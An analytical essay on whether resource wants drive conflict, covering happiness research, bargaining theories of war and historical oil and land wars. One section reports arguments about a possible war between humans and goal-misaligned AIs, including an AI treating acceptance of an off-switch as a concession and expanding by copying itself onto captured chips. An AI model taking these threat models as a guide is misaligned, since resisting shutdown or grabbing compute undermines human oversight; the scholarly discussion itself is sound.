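Studies of whole countries come closer to showing what a general expansion of wealth would do. The economist Richard Easterlin noticed in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet average happiness doesn't necessarily rise as the country gets richer. *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (2013) reports no income level beyond which well-being stops rising with income, either between countries or within them. Using Gallup data from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019, Oparina, Clark and Layard found in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* that income raises happiness in low-income countries, both between people and over time, while the results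 for middle-income countries were mixed. Over longer periods, O'Connor finds no meaningful link between economic growth and changes in happiness, even in less developed countries.

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, used four rounds of a European survey conducted between 2006 and 2023, with 177,948 respondents in 33 countries. They link higher national income to both better daily emotions and higher life satisfaction, and argue that earlier studies may have missed the link to emotions because they asked yes-or-no questions. They also cite work that found a strong link between income and satisfaction over short periods and a weaker one over long periods, which might explain part of the disagreement between Oparina and O'Connor.

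The disagreement matters for the resource motive because Easterlin's finding is usually explained by people getting used to what they have or comparing themselves with their neighbours. If comparison is the reason, making both halves of the valley richer would leave North no more content, whereas taking South's plots would raise North above its neighbour.

None of this evidence covers amounts as large as a coalition might control after a vast expansion. The people on the Forbes list can pay others to work for them, but a coalition that seized everything would have nobody left to hire. It might, however, be able to get things that no billionaire can buy now, such as a much longer life. A scale that stops at 7 or 10 also can't measure satisfaction far above today's levels. And people want things for reasons other than their own happiness. For example, someone may want a shrine to stand for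 a thousand years, even though they won't be alive to enjoy it for most of that time.

### Food, energy, money, luxuries and compute

Food is the clearest example of a want that can be satisfied, but demand can rise again if the population grows or if people develop a taste for foods that need more land, such as beef. Living space is similar up to a point. A family with enough bedrooms and a garden gains little from a tenth spare room, but it may want the hill with the best view, and there may be only one such hill.

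People want only a limited amount of energy for warmth, light, travel and running ordinary machines, but new kinds of machines create new demand. A household that has no use for ten times as much electricity today might find one if it could make its own fuel or launch its own spacecraft. Its present consumption is therefore a poor guide to how much it would eventually want.

The want for money lasts as long as the want for anything it can buy, so every new thing for sale can renew it. Even a want that can be satisfied can justify saving a large sum. For example, someone who wants $40,000 a year for 30 years of retirement needs $1.2 million, ignoring interest. They have no reason to save more unless they expect to live longer, fear a crash or hope to leave something to their children.

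Whether the want for a luxury runs out depends largely on whether the owner wants the object itself or the distinction of having it. A comfortable bed is just as comfortable when everyone has one, but a famous painting may lose much of its appeal to a collector if perfect copies hang in every house.

The demand for compute is limited when it serves a task with an end, such as designing a bridge or finding a treatment for one disease. Once the task is done, more chips add nothing. Open-ended research can always use more, and so can a contest in which the side with more chips wins. Demand would become very large if minds came to live on the chips, because they would need compute to survive.

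### Rank and power

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in the 1970s. He argued that growth can provide more and more ordinary goods but can't provide more top jobs or more houses in unspoilt countryside. As people get richer, they spend more of their effort competing for these scarce goods. Standing on tiptoe helps one person in a crowd see better, but when everyone does it, they are all less comfortable and nobody sees better.

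Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people care about relative position by asking them to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent had a lower income but earned more than other people. In the other, the respondent had a higher income but earned less than other people. Many chose the lower income and higher rank. They gave up no real money by answering, so this is weak evidence that they would do so for rank, and weaker evidence that they would fight for it.

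Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied the actual incomes and emotions of 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. They concluded that higher absolute income and higher income relative to others both reduce negative emotions, but only higher relative income increases positive ones. If that holds more widely, making everyone richer could relieve much misery without giving people the pleasure of getting ahead of others.

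The desire for power over others is hard to satisfy for a similar reason. Bostrom and colleagues think that for typical people, the value of additional power falls rapidly. Most would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people and a 90% chance of no power. That seems right, but the example depends mostly on the fear of losing control of one's own life. A ruler whose own freedom is safe doesn't face that risk, and people who value power over others unusually highly are the most likely to seek office.

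Everyone can have control over their own life, and that control may be much of what people want from money. In the phone study, Killingsworth found that a sense of control statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and daily wellbeing. Power over other people can't be shared in the same way, because anyone who gives orders needs someone else to obey them.

### Longer lives, more copies and boundless projects

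A want that is limited each year can still add up to an enormous total over a very long life. A person who needs $40,000 a year would need $40 million to live for a thousand years on savings that earned nothing. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who expect very long lives may also come to care about economic benefits in the remote future, because they might live to enjoy them. A person with modest wants and an indefinite lifespan could therefore have reason to secure resources that a similar person today would ignore. Still, the total is finite for any finite life, and a reliable yearly income would serve as well as a hoard.

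The desire to make copies of oneself is harder to satisfy. If minds can run on computers, a person might make many copies of themselves, each with its own needs. Even if each copy needed little, their total needs would grow with their number. If the population doubled every year, a thousandfold increase in resources would leave each mind with no more than it started with after about ten years. Differences in temperament make this worse, because those who copy themselves most will soon outnumber those who don't.

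Bostrom and colleagues conclude that such a society would have to limit the creation of new minds or accept that many would get only enough resources to keep them working. They suggest, among other things, that anyone who creates a mind must first set aside enough to guarantee it a good life. This prevents poverty among the copies, but someone could still want more copies and would then have a reason to acquire the resources to set aside for them. Copying might also be a way to gain power, because if each copy had a vote and shared its maker's opinions, people could win elections by making enough copies of themselves.

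Moral projects can require just as many resources. For anyone who thinks that a good life counts the same wherever and whenever someone lives it, value grows linearly with the number of good lives. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support about 10³⁵ human lives over its remaining lifetime, so such a project could use all of Earth's resources and still have uses for more.

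MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives another reason why plenty might not be enough. He describes a common-sense utopia, a society like ours but without its most glaring flaws and with an abundance of what people want today. He argues that reaching this utopia might be a very small improvement compared with going from there to the best futures humanity could achieve. Someone who agrees will still care what happens to resources once everyone is comfortable. MacAskill warns against committing to any one vision and hopes for a world in which many moral views can flourish. But a coalition certain of its own vision could accept his view of the stakes and ignore the warning.

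### Can some people be on top while everyone has plenty?

One reply to the worry about positional goods is that unequal rank doesn't require anyone to be poor. A chess champion outranks every other player without taking their food, and a society can have many such rankings, so someone low on one may be high on another. There is also evidence that people can live with inequality reasonably well. A meta-analysis of 168 studies with more than 11 million participants, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, found that people in more unequal areas do not report lower wellbeing.

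The reply works when the prize is separate from what the losers need. It is much weaker when coalitions measure rank by their share of land or compute, because then one can rise only by taking from another. If North wants twice as many plots as South, it can leave South with 33 of the valley's 100, which may be enough to live on. If it wants a hundred times as many, it has to leave South with one. A larger valley would make both shares easier to live on, but South would still have to accept the smaller one, and it may want to be first too.

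Some people who want rank also want the other side to be worse off. A ruler who enjoys seeing his neighbours humbled gains nothing from an arrangement in which they prosper as equals. Epsilon-magnanimity doesn't cover this case, because he objects to their wellbeing itself, not to the resources it would take.

The inequality studies provide little evidence about either problem, because they measure the wellbeing of residents who mostly live under a common government, not the behaviour of two coalitions that both want to be first. Lebow's finding that great powers often fight over standing is closer to that situation. Abundance that depends on the winner's goodwill is also insecure, since a coalition powerful enough to guarantee everyone a share is usually powerful enough to take it back.

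## Why would anyone fight over what could be divided?

War destroys some of what the two sides want. If North and South knew how a war would end, they could divide the valley that way today and keep the barns, ditches and soldiers they would lose by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treats the recurrence of wars despite such losses as the central puzzle. He argues that an explanation must show why the two sides couldn't find a settlement that both preferred, as well as why a side might gain from fighting. The break-even probability is therefore only part of the answer, because it compares an attack with North's present 50 plots and leaves out anything South might offer.

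### The range of possible bargains

Suppose all 100 plots are in dispute, North has a 60% chance of winning them all, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 plots by fighting. If each side values every additional plot equally, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 plots to North and 40 − 10 = 30 to South. North prefers any peaceful share above 50 to war. South prefers any peaceful share above 30, which leaves North with less than 70. Every division that gives North between 50 and 70 plots is therefore better than war for both.

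This interval, called the bargaining range, runs from p − c(North) to p + c(South), where p is North's chance of winning and each c is that side's cost of war as a share of the total. Its width is the sum of the two costs, however strong North is. Fearon's argument assumes that there is a true chance of victory on which both sides could in principle agree, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough to land inside the range.

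Risk aversion widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. Suppose each side also has wealth worth 20 plots outside the valley, from which it would pay for the war, and values its total holdings logarithmically. North would end up with 110 if it won and 10 if it lost. A 60% chance of victory is worth about as much to North as a certain total of 42, so it would accept as few as 22 of the valley's plots. South would accept as few as 6. The range for North's share therefore grows from 50–70 plots to 22–94. Diminishing marginal value makes peace easier to reach, but a risk-averse South might give up nearly the whole valley to avoid a war.

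The range of acceptable splits depends on each side's power and need not be fair. If North's chance of winning rose to 80%, war would be worth 70 plots to it, so it would no longer accept an equal split. South would still do better to hand over 20 plots and keep 30 than to fight for an expected 10. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that in a single round of bargaining, with no secrets, the threatened side always prefers to make the concession, however large, because it keeps whatever the war would have destroyed. A strong coalition that wants its neighbour's land should therefore be able to get much of it by threat alone. In this theory, the desire for resources explains who gives way to whom, but the fighting must have some other explanation.

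### Hidden strength

The two sides may disagree about how likely each is to win. If North thinks its chance is 80% and South thinks North's chance is only 50%, North will demand at least 70 plots and South will offer no more than 60, so no division is acceptable to both.

Fearon argues that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chance of winning, so if they disagree, one side must know something the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by talking, but each has a reason to lie. Suppose South thinks North is equally likely to have a strong army, with an 80% chance of winning, or a weak one, with a 40% chance. A strong North would accept 70 plots and a weak one 30. If South offers 70, it keeps 30 plots for certain. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when North is weak but fights a war worth only 10 to it when North is strong, for an average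 of 40. South therefore offers 30 and accepts a 50% chance of war. North can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak North would announce the same thing to get the extra 40 plots.

Diminishing marginal value also makes a fight less likely here. If South had the outside wealth and logarithmic values from the earlier example, it would make the higher offer and avoid the risk.

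A signal of strength is believable only if a weaker side would not dare to send it. Mobilising an army can be a believable signal for this reason, but it also makes war more likely. Revealing a military advantage can also destroy it. In Fearon's example, Japan couldn't prove to Russia in 1904 how well it would fight without giving away how it planned to win.

Powell thinks this explanation accounts for why wars start better than why they last. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After that long, the fighters usually know a good deal about each other's strength and determination.

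### Goods that nobody can split

North and South might both want a single hilltop shrine, and half a shrine may be worth nothing to either. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war in principle but doubts that this often happens. One side can pay the other or give way on a different issue, or the two can take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

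Powell goes further, arguing that war over the shrine is itself a lottery, in which North has a 60% chance of winning and both sides suffer losses. A peaceful lottery at the same odds would be better for both, but the loser may refuse to hand over the shrine. Arbitration likewise saves the expense of a lawsuit only if the loser can't then go to court. The obstacle to a peaceful settlement is therefore a lack of trust that the loser will accept the result, rather than the difficulty of dividing the shrine. Most of the resources in this report's table are easy to divide anyway, since two coalitions can share land by the plot and a power station by the hour.

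### Promises that one side will want to break

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer some deal to war but one of them would later have reason to break it. Suppose North has a 30% chance of winning a war today but will have a 70% chance from next year on, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the valley's 100 plots. If South attacks now, it can expect 70% of the remaining 80 plots, or 56 plots' harvest a year. If it waits, North will be able to expect 56 from a war, so South will have to leave North at least that much and keep at most 44. Even if North lends South the whole valley this year, South's harvests over five years will total at most 100 + 4 × 44 = 276, less than the 5 × 56 = 280 it can expect from attacking now.

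North and South would both be better off with a permanent split of 35 plots for North and 65 for South, and North would gladly promise it. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that such a promise will be worthless once the rising side is dominant. Even if South doesn't fear an attack, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept then. When both sides care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is that the shift in the chance of victory exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that war destroys. In this valley, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

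An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose again that war costs each side 10 plots, but North's chance of winning is 75% if it attacks first and 45% if South does. North will then hold back only for more than 65 plots and South only for more than 45. Together they would need more than 110 plots, and the valley has 100. Following Powell, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the choice as one between striking now and letting the advantage pass to the opponent. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often shrinks the range of divisions that both sides would accept, which makes bluffing and mistakes more dangerous.

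Promises can also fail inside a coalition. Suppose North's ruling faction gets nine-tenths of the state's land while in power and one-tenth otherwise. It has an even chance of keeping power in peacetime and would certainly keep it after a victory. A peaceful share is therefore worth half its size to the faction. War would destroy a fifth of the valley, leaving 80 plots, and North would have a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 80, or about 43 plots, to the faction. To prefer peace, the faction would need North's share to be more than 86 plots, but South would not give up more than 68. If the faction's opponents could promise it a secure share of the land, North would not need the war. Powell sets out this case formally. It is probably common, because the people who decide on war are seldom the whole coalition.

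None of this predicts particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining any one war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Resources that are also weapons

Land feeds soldiers and provides high ground, energy runs factories and moves armies, and compute can run the AI systems that design weapons or break into an enemy's networks. If South gives up some of these resources, it will be weaker, and North can use its new strength to demand more. South might be willing to give up 10 plots of land if that settled the dispute for good, but refuse to give up even one if each concession would lead to another.

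Unlike giving up chips, giving up paintings or fine wine doesn't make a coalition easier to attack. A dispute over luxuries should therefore be easier to settle than one over chips of equal value. Money falls in between, since it can buy either.

Chips may be an extreme case. In the discussion of *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on how to treat agents with different values, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that an AI could use captured chips to run more copies of itself. A human army that captures a village doesn't gain loyal soldiers in the same way. Byrnes suggests that this could weaken the usual advantage of getting on with others, since an AI that wanted allies could copy itself.

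Concessions of this kind don't always lead to war. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that the two sides never fight if small transfers of land produce only small changes in power. The stronger side keeps demanding a little more, each time as much as the other will accept without fighting. War can break out when one more transfer would cause a sudden jump in power, such as when the next plot contains the only mountain pass. How large the jump must be depends partly on which side has the stronger bargaining position. Peace can still be unfair, since South can lose plot after plot without a battle.

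### Attacking to be safe

North can have a motive to attack even if the marginal value of land diminishes so sharply that it wants only 50 plots and has no use for a fifty-first. Suppose South has found iron in the hills, and within a year its chance of winning a war will rise from 40% to 90%. South will then be able to expect 80 plots from a war, which is 90 minus 10 for the costs of fighting, so it will leave North no more than 20. If North attacks now, it has a 60% chance of securing the 50 plots it wants, for an average of 30. It also has a 40% chance of losing and bearing war costs worth 10 plots, which lowers the average to 26. Attacking now is therefore better for North than having 20 plots every year from then on.

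North attacks for security, because of what South could do with its resources, even though North doesn't want to use them itself. Hobbes's people of modest wants are in the same position. How much land North needs to be safe depends on how much South has, so satiable wants guarantee peace only between coalitions that can protect what they have without undue sacrifice.

The expense of staying armed can itself cause war, though many models of war leave it out. Powell calculates that for patient states, if deterrence takes the harvest of 12 plots from each side every year and one war would permanently destroy only 20 plots, at least one side would do better by trying to eliminate the other. He quotes President Eisenhower worrying in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

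In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asks what happens when a rival's values favour expansion. He is fairly optimistic about ordinary arms races, because everyone in them would be better off with smaller arsenals and so has reason to agree to stop. He is more worried about "locust-like" agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some other purpose would not burn it, and could fall behind. Agents with good values might also be slowed by scruples about lying or by the need to protect frail human bodies.

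Fearon's argument helps to explain why it is so hard to bargain with locusts. It assumes that fighting is a loss, except for states that enjoy it for its own sake. A coalition that loves building weapons and burning fuel comes close to that exception. It might accept half the valley while it was weak, but it would use all of that land to grow stronger, so the agreement would only postpone the danger. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require restraining such agents a good deal. He also finds the idea frightening, because whoever enforces limits on growth and military power could become a tyrant or end all experiment. Real coalitions are rarely as single-minded as locusts, and a coalition that wants its neighbour's land has an incentive to call the neighbour a locust.

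### The paradox of power

A poorer coalition can be more dangerous than a richer one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the poorer side often has more reason to invest in fighting, because it has less of its own to lose and more to take. A contest can therefore leave the poorer side with a larger share than it started with, a result he called the paradox of power.

In a simple version, North has resources worth 70 and South has 30. Each divides them between production and arms. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and each side takes a share of the pool equal to its share of the arms. If North spends A on arms and South spends B, North receives

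A/(A + B) × (100 − A − B)

and South receives the rest. Each side keeps arming until one more unit of arms would cost it as much as it gained. This happens when both spend 25. North then produces 45 and South only 5, and each takes half of the 50. South has spent five-sixths of its resources on arms and ended up level with a rival that began more than twice as rich.

Both would be better off if neither armed, since North would keep 70 and South 30. But South can't safely disarm alone, because even a small northern army could then take everything. The model is of little use for explaining open war because, as Powell notes, economists' models of this kind usually include a choice of how much to spend on arms but no decision to attack. The equal outcome also depends on the assumption that each side's share rises gradually with its arms. If a slight lead were enough to win the whole valley, South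 could not keep up with North, which has 70 to spend. Advanced AI might make conflicts more decisive in this way, which would give the richer side the advantage.

### Humans, AIs and coalitions that use them

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AIs that can reason strategically, have roughly human-level power and have goals that conflict with ours. He argues that the usual obstacles to a bargain would be especially severe.

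Humans and AIs would find it hard to agree on who would win a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, there has been no war between humans and AIs to learn from, and people may refuse to believe that a machine could be a serious opponent. The balance of power could also shift quickly as developers add computing power and data, as new abilities appear suddenly, or as AIs improve other AIs. Some of the most important bargains would themselves shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

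Goldstein also fears that such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a river or spare each other's cities because each expects the other to do the same. In his numerical example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint, but a side that shows restraint alone gets nothing. A side that fights without limits gets 0.3 if its enemy shows restraint and 0.1 if it doesn't. Restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it too. AIs may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, which would make it harder to be that confident.

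The argument about shifting power applies almost completely to coalitions of people who use AI. A firm or state whose systems were about to improve greatly would struggle to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use the advantage. The argument about uncertainty over who would win also largely applies, since nobody has much experience of war between two sides with very advanced AI. The argument about limits is much weaker, because the people in both coalitions would have bodies, families, cities and borders. Goldstein's point that data centres may stand inside cities still applies, though.

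Goldstein says that no obvious compromise is possible over an AI's right to improve itself, because even a limited right shifts some power. This seems too pessimistic, since Fearon's result on small transfers suggests that the size and speed of the shift matter more than whether one occurs. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth, and both would also help two human coalitions watching each other's data centres.

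### What could make a division hold?

Strong defences help even when neither side trusts the other. Suppose North has a 45% chance of winning if it attacks but 75% if it defends, and war again costs each side 10 plots. North would then not attack if it had more than 35 plots, and South would not attack if it had more than 15. Any division that gives North between 35 and 85 plots is therefore safe from attack, whereas no division was safe in the earlier example, where the attacker had the advantage.

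Whether future technology will favour defence is uncertain. Byrnes suggests that tiny machines that ignore boundaries may prove much easier to build than machines that respect boundaries or defend against those that don't. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage in space. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this.

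Gradual exchange helps because neither side has much to gain by cheating on the next step. Two coalitions could dismantle weapons or transfer chips a few at a time, each waiting for the other before going on. A rising coalition can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive for a preventive war. These methods require power that can be divided into small pieces, so they would be of little use if one coalition suddenly developed an AI that could defeat all the others.

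A more ambitious idea is for the parties to build their own enforcer. Byrnes had asked how one AI could prove to another that it really runs the program it hands over for inspection. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that two AIs could openly build a third from scratch to carry out their deal, and take turns handing it their resources in small amounts. The third AI could also examine each party's secrets and check its claims without passing the secrets on. Wei Dai, who also took part in the discussion, credits the idea to Tim Freeman, who had suggested it earlier on a mailing list.

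The proposal addresses both main obstacles to a bargain. An inspector that could confirm North's strength without revealing its battle plan would have solved Japan's problem in 1904. An enforcer that controlled the resources would hold North to its promise after its power grew. Because the handover happens in small steps, neither party has to give up everything before the other gives up anything.

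But the two parties must be able to tell that the new AI will do what they designed it to do, that neither has a secret way to control it, and that neither has hidden an army or a data centre. An enforcer strong enough to hold both of them to the deal is also strong enough to rule them. Human coalitions might not fully understand the machine they were trusting, so a joint inspector with no power to enforce anything seems a more realistic place for them to start. The inspector would reduce bluffing, though it could not stop a rising coalition from breaking its word.

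### Better promises also make better threats

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that superintelligence could make ironclad contracts possible and let groups with different values trade far more than they can today. It also describes extortion as a credible commitment to make the world worse by the victim's standards unless the victim gives in. Together, these points imply that technology for making contracts binding would also make threats more credible.

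Suppose North has a 55% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 plots by fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 45 plots to North, so it would rather keep its 50, and South can safely ignore a threat to attack. Now suppose North hands its army to a machine that will certainly attack unless South gives up 14 plots. War is worth only 35 plots to South, and giving up 14 would leave it with 36. South gives them up, and North gains from threatening a war it did not want to fight. If South were risk-averse, North could demand more.

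South could protect itself by making its own binding promise never to pay. If South does so first and North knows it, North gains nothing from the threat. If both bind themselves before learning what the other has done, they fight a war that neither wanted. Each therefore has an incentive to commit early, which makes careful negotiation harder.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with good values may lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody ever carries out a threat, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves. Threats that people do carry out could be worse. Someone who wants to extort an animal lover, for instance, might create suffering on a large scale to make the threat believable. If bad outcomes matter more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on such threats could cancel much of the good that trade achieves.

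A joint enforcer could enforce trades but refuse to enforce threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every party would agree to a legal system that reliably did this, or that it would last. Threats would be hard to tell from trades in the valley, where North could describe its offer to leave South alone in return for 14 plots as payment for protection in the contract. A coalition that expected to gain from extortion would also have little reason to join, unless the others could offer it more than it expected to gain from its threats.

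## When have groups killed or conquered for land, oil and money?

In theory, North should be able to get much of what it wants from South by bargaining or threats, without a war. Yet many attackers in history have ended up with their victims' land or oil, though that alone doesn't show why they attacked. The resource may have been their aim, a way to pay for a war they were fighting for other reasons, or a pretext that sounded better than the real motive.

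### Chimpanzees that killed and gained land

The best measurements of what groups gain by killing come from chimpanzees. In 2010 the primatologists John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler described the Ngogo community in Uganda's Kibale National Park. Between 1998 and 2008 its members killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of them in a region to the northeast. In 2009 the community moved into part of that region, which added 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%, to its territory. Nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo, according to The University Record's *Chimpanzee gangs kill for land, new study shows*, so feeding by researchers can't explain these killings, as some critics had said it explained the violence that Jane Goodall saw elsewhere.

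*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the killers benefited from the extra land. Females gave birth to 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. A female who lived to 50 could expect 2.2 of her offspring to reach that age under the earlier conditions, and 7.4 under the later ones. Males did nearly all the killing, and they shared the benefit because they fathered all the community's infants.

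These effects are large, but the sample is very small. Wood and colleagues compare one community before and after one expansion, and the percentages correspond to roughly six infant deaths in the first period and three in the second. They estimate that the risk of death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.5 to 21.5 times. They checked whether the forest had simply become more fruitful and found that the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion.

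The Ngogo chimpanzees gained land and safety together, so even here Hobbes's motives of gain and distrust are hard to separate. Chimpanzees from other groups often kill infants, and the Ngogo chimpanzees had just killed many of their neighbours. Some of the infants may have survived because their mothers ate better, and others because fewer enemies were left. The benefit also doesn't prove that any chimpanzee was trying to get land. Natural selection could favour males who attack strangers whenever it is safe, and the group could gain territory years later without any of them having planned it.

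The comparison with humans needs even more care. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that attacks between groups kill 69 to 287 of every 100,000 chimpanzees a year, similar to the rates in human societies that live by hunting, gathering or subsistence farming. But the two species could have developed this behaviour separately, as *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they often spend long periods with other groups, though *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes an exception. Mitani doubted that the killings at Ngogo were the same as war, but they do show that a coalition can benefit from killing its neighbours even when it takes only space to feed in.

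### Do states fight over oil?

Oil is the resource most often suspected of causing wars between states. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) tested whether the location of oil affects the likelihood of war. For example, suppose South has a rich iron mine. North can seize it in a short campaign if it lies just across the border, but has to conquer nearly everything in between if it lies at the far end of the valley. If North also has a mine beside the border, it has to be more careful, because it could lose that mine in the same war.

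Caselli and colleagues predicted that conflict between two countries is more likely when at least one has resources, when those resources are close to the shared border, and, if both have them, when one country's are closer to the border than the other's. They compared pairs of countries by how far their oilfields were from the border. The location of oil was an important predictor of conflict after the Second World War, and the risk was highest when only one country had oil and its oil was near the border.

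This is better evidence than a list of wars in oil-rich regions, because the location of oil depends on geology. It is still imperfect, because people decide where to drill and where to draw borders, and may consider their neighbours in both decisions. The bigger limitation is that the conflicts in such data include uses of force far short of war.

In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding counts 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained, or was believed to contain, oil or gas. They range from Turkish jets crossing into Greek airspace to the two world wars. She concludes that no state started any of the major wars to get oil. States did fight for oil about 20 times, but these "oil spats", as she calls them, were brief and mostly nonfatal clashes, generally between countries that were already hostile.

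In several famous oil wars, the attackers wanted oil as a means to another end. Germany invaded the Caucasus and Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies because they needed fuel for wars they had already begun. Meierding argues that neither would have fought for oil without those wars.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is harder to fit into her account. Using records that American forces captured in 2003, she argues that Saddam Hussein was mainly afraid of the United States. He believed it was encouraging Kuwait to pump too much oil to ruin Iraq, which was deep in debt after its war with Iran. She seems right about his fear, but oil was still part of his motive, because he feared running out of oil money and Kuwait's wells offered a way to get more.

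Meierding has to judge each government's main motive, which is open to dispute when leaders had several. Her list also covers only fights that happened, so it leaves out any weak state that gave up an oilfield to avoid a war. Bargaining theory suggests that strong states would usually get oilfields this way. Her findings are compatible with those of Caselli and colleagues if oil near a border makes neighbours quarrel over it but seldom makes one conquer the other.

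She argues that oil wars are rare because an attacker gets much less from valuable oil fields than their reserves would suggest. Invasion can wreck the wells, and an occupied population can sabotage them. Other countries may respond with sanctions or force, and oil companies may refuse to invest in fields whose ownership is in doubt.

### Does conquest still pay?

The political scientist Peter Liberman studied occupied industrial societies in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He challenged the idea that a modern industrial economy is worth much less to a conqueror than oil wells, which are simpler to run, because its people have to cooperate to keep it working. His cases include Western Europe under Nazi Germany, the Ruhr under French and Belgian troops in the 1920s, Japan's empire, and Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union.

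Liberman found that a ruthless conqueror could extract a great deal. In some years of the German occupation, France handed over more than a third of its national output. Modernity helped the occupier in some ways. People in an industrial city depend on wages, electricity and food deliveries, all of which an occupier can cut off, so most went to work because they needed to eat. The occupier can also use the existing tax offices, railways and police.

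The cases are few, and several of the occupations were short. Liberman also asks a narrower question than North, namely how much a conqueror can get out of a country once it is beaten. A coalition deciding whether to attack also has to consider what it would spend and lose in beating that country. Germany collected its money from France after a campaign of about six weeks, but went on to lose the world war. French wealth helped pay for Hitler's war, but he was fighting it for other reasons.

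Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that the spread of production across borders has since reduced the gain from conquest. Multinational firms now make the parts of one product in many countries, so a conqueror that seizes an aircraft factory may get the wings but not the engines. Knowledge-based industries depend on skilled people, who may leave or stop having useful ideas. Foreign investors also avoid occupied countries.

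Suppose victory again leaves North with 90 plots, but the 40 it takes from South are only half as productive under occupation. Victory is then worth 70 of North's own plots. If defeat would leave North with 5, its break-even probability of winning rises from 0.53 to 0.69 with linear value, and from 0.80 to 0.87 with logarithmic value. If the captured plots produced nothing, even certain victory would not justify the attack.

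Brooks's argument applies mainly to the most advanced economies. It gives much less reason to think a country is safe if its wealth is mostly oil or minerals, or if multinational firms have invested little there. It is also hard to test, because hardly anyone has tried to conquer an advanced economy since 1945, and nuclear weapons and American alliances could explain that as well as his theory does. Brooks and Liberman disagree partly because they are considering different periods. I.G. Farben could use a French chemical plant in 1941 more easily than a conqueror could use one link in a global supply chain now.

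### Why higher wages and richer loot have opposite effects

Civil wars provide far more cases than wars between states, and their fighters are often poor. Suppose a young man can earn 10 a day picking coffee. Joining an armed group that lives by robbery would bring him the equivalent of 8 after allowing for the danger, so he picks coffee. He has a reason to join if the price of coffee collapses and his wage falls to 6, or if his wage stays at 10 but an oil boom raises his share of the loot to 12.

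A rise in the price of almost any product has two opposing effects on conflict. It raises workers' pay, so people give up more if they leave work to fight, which economists call the opportunity cost effect. It also leaves more to steal, which they call the rapacity effect. Which effect is stronger depends on how the product is made. Coffee takes many workers to produce, so a good part of a higher price reaches them. An oilfield needs few, so most of the extra money goes to companies and governments, and an armed group can try to extort it from them.

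Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied how violence in Colombia's municipalities changed as world coffee and oil prices rose and fell between 1988 and 2005. They compared municipalities that grew a lot of coffee with those that grew little, and municipalities that had oil with those that didn't. When coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, the average coffee-growing municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks and 31% more paramilitary attacks than it would otherwise have had. When oil prices rose, by contrast, paramilitary attacks increased more in municipalities that produced oil than in those that didn't.

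Dube and Vargas also examined the steps between price changes and violence. Lower coffee prices reduced wages in coffee-growing areas. Higher oil prices raised local governments' revenue, and kidnappings of politicians also rose, as one would expect if armed groups were after the public budget. An important limitation is that the study compares places with each other, so it may not show whether violence rose in Colombia as a whole. If paramilitaries moved from a quiet district to an oil district, violence would fall in the first and rise in the second, and the national total might not change.

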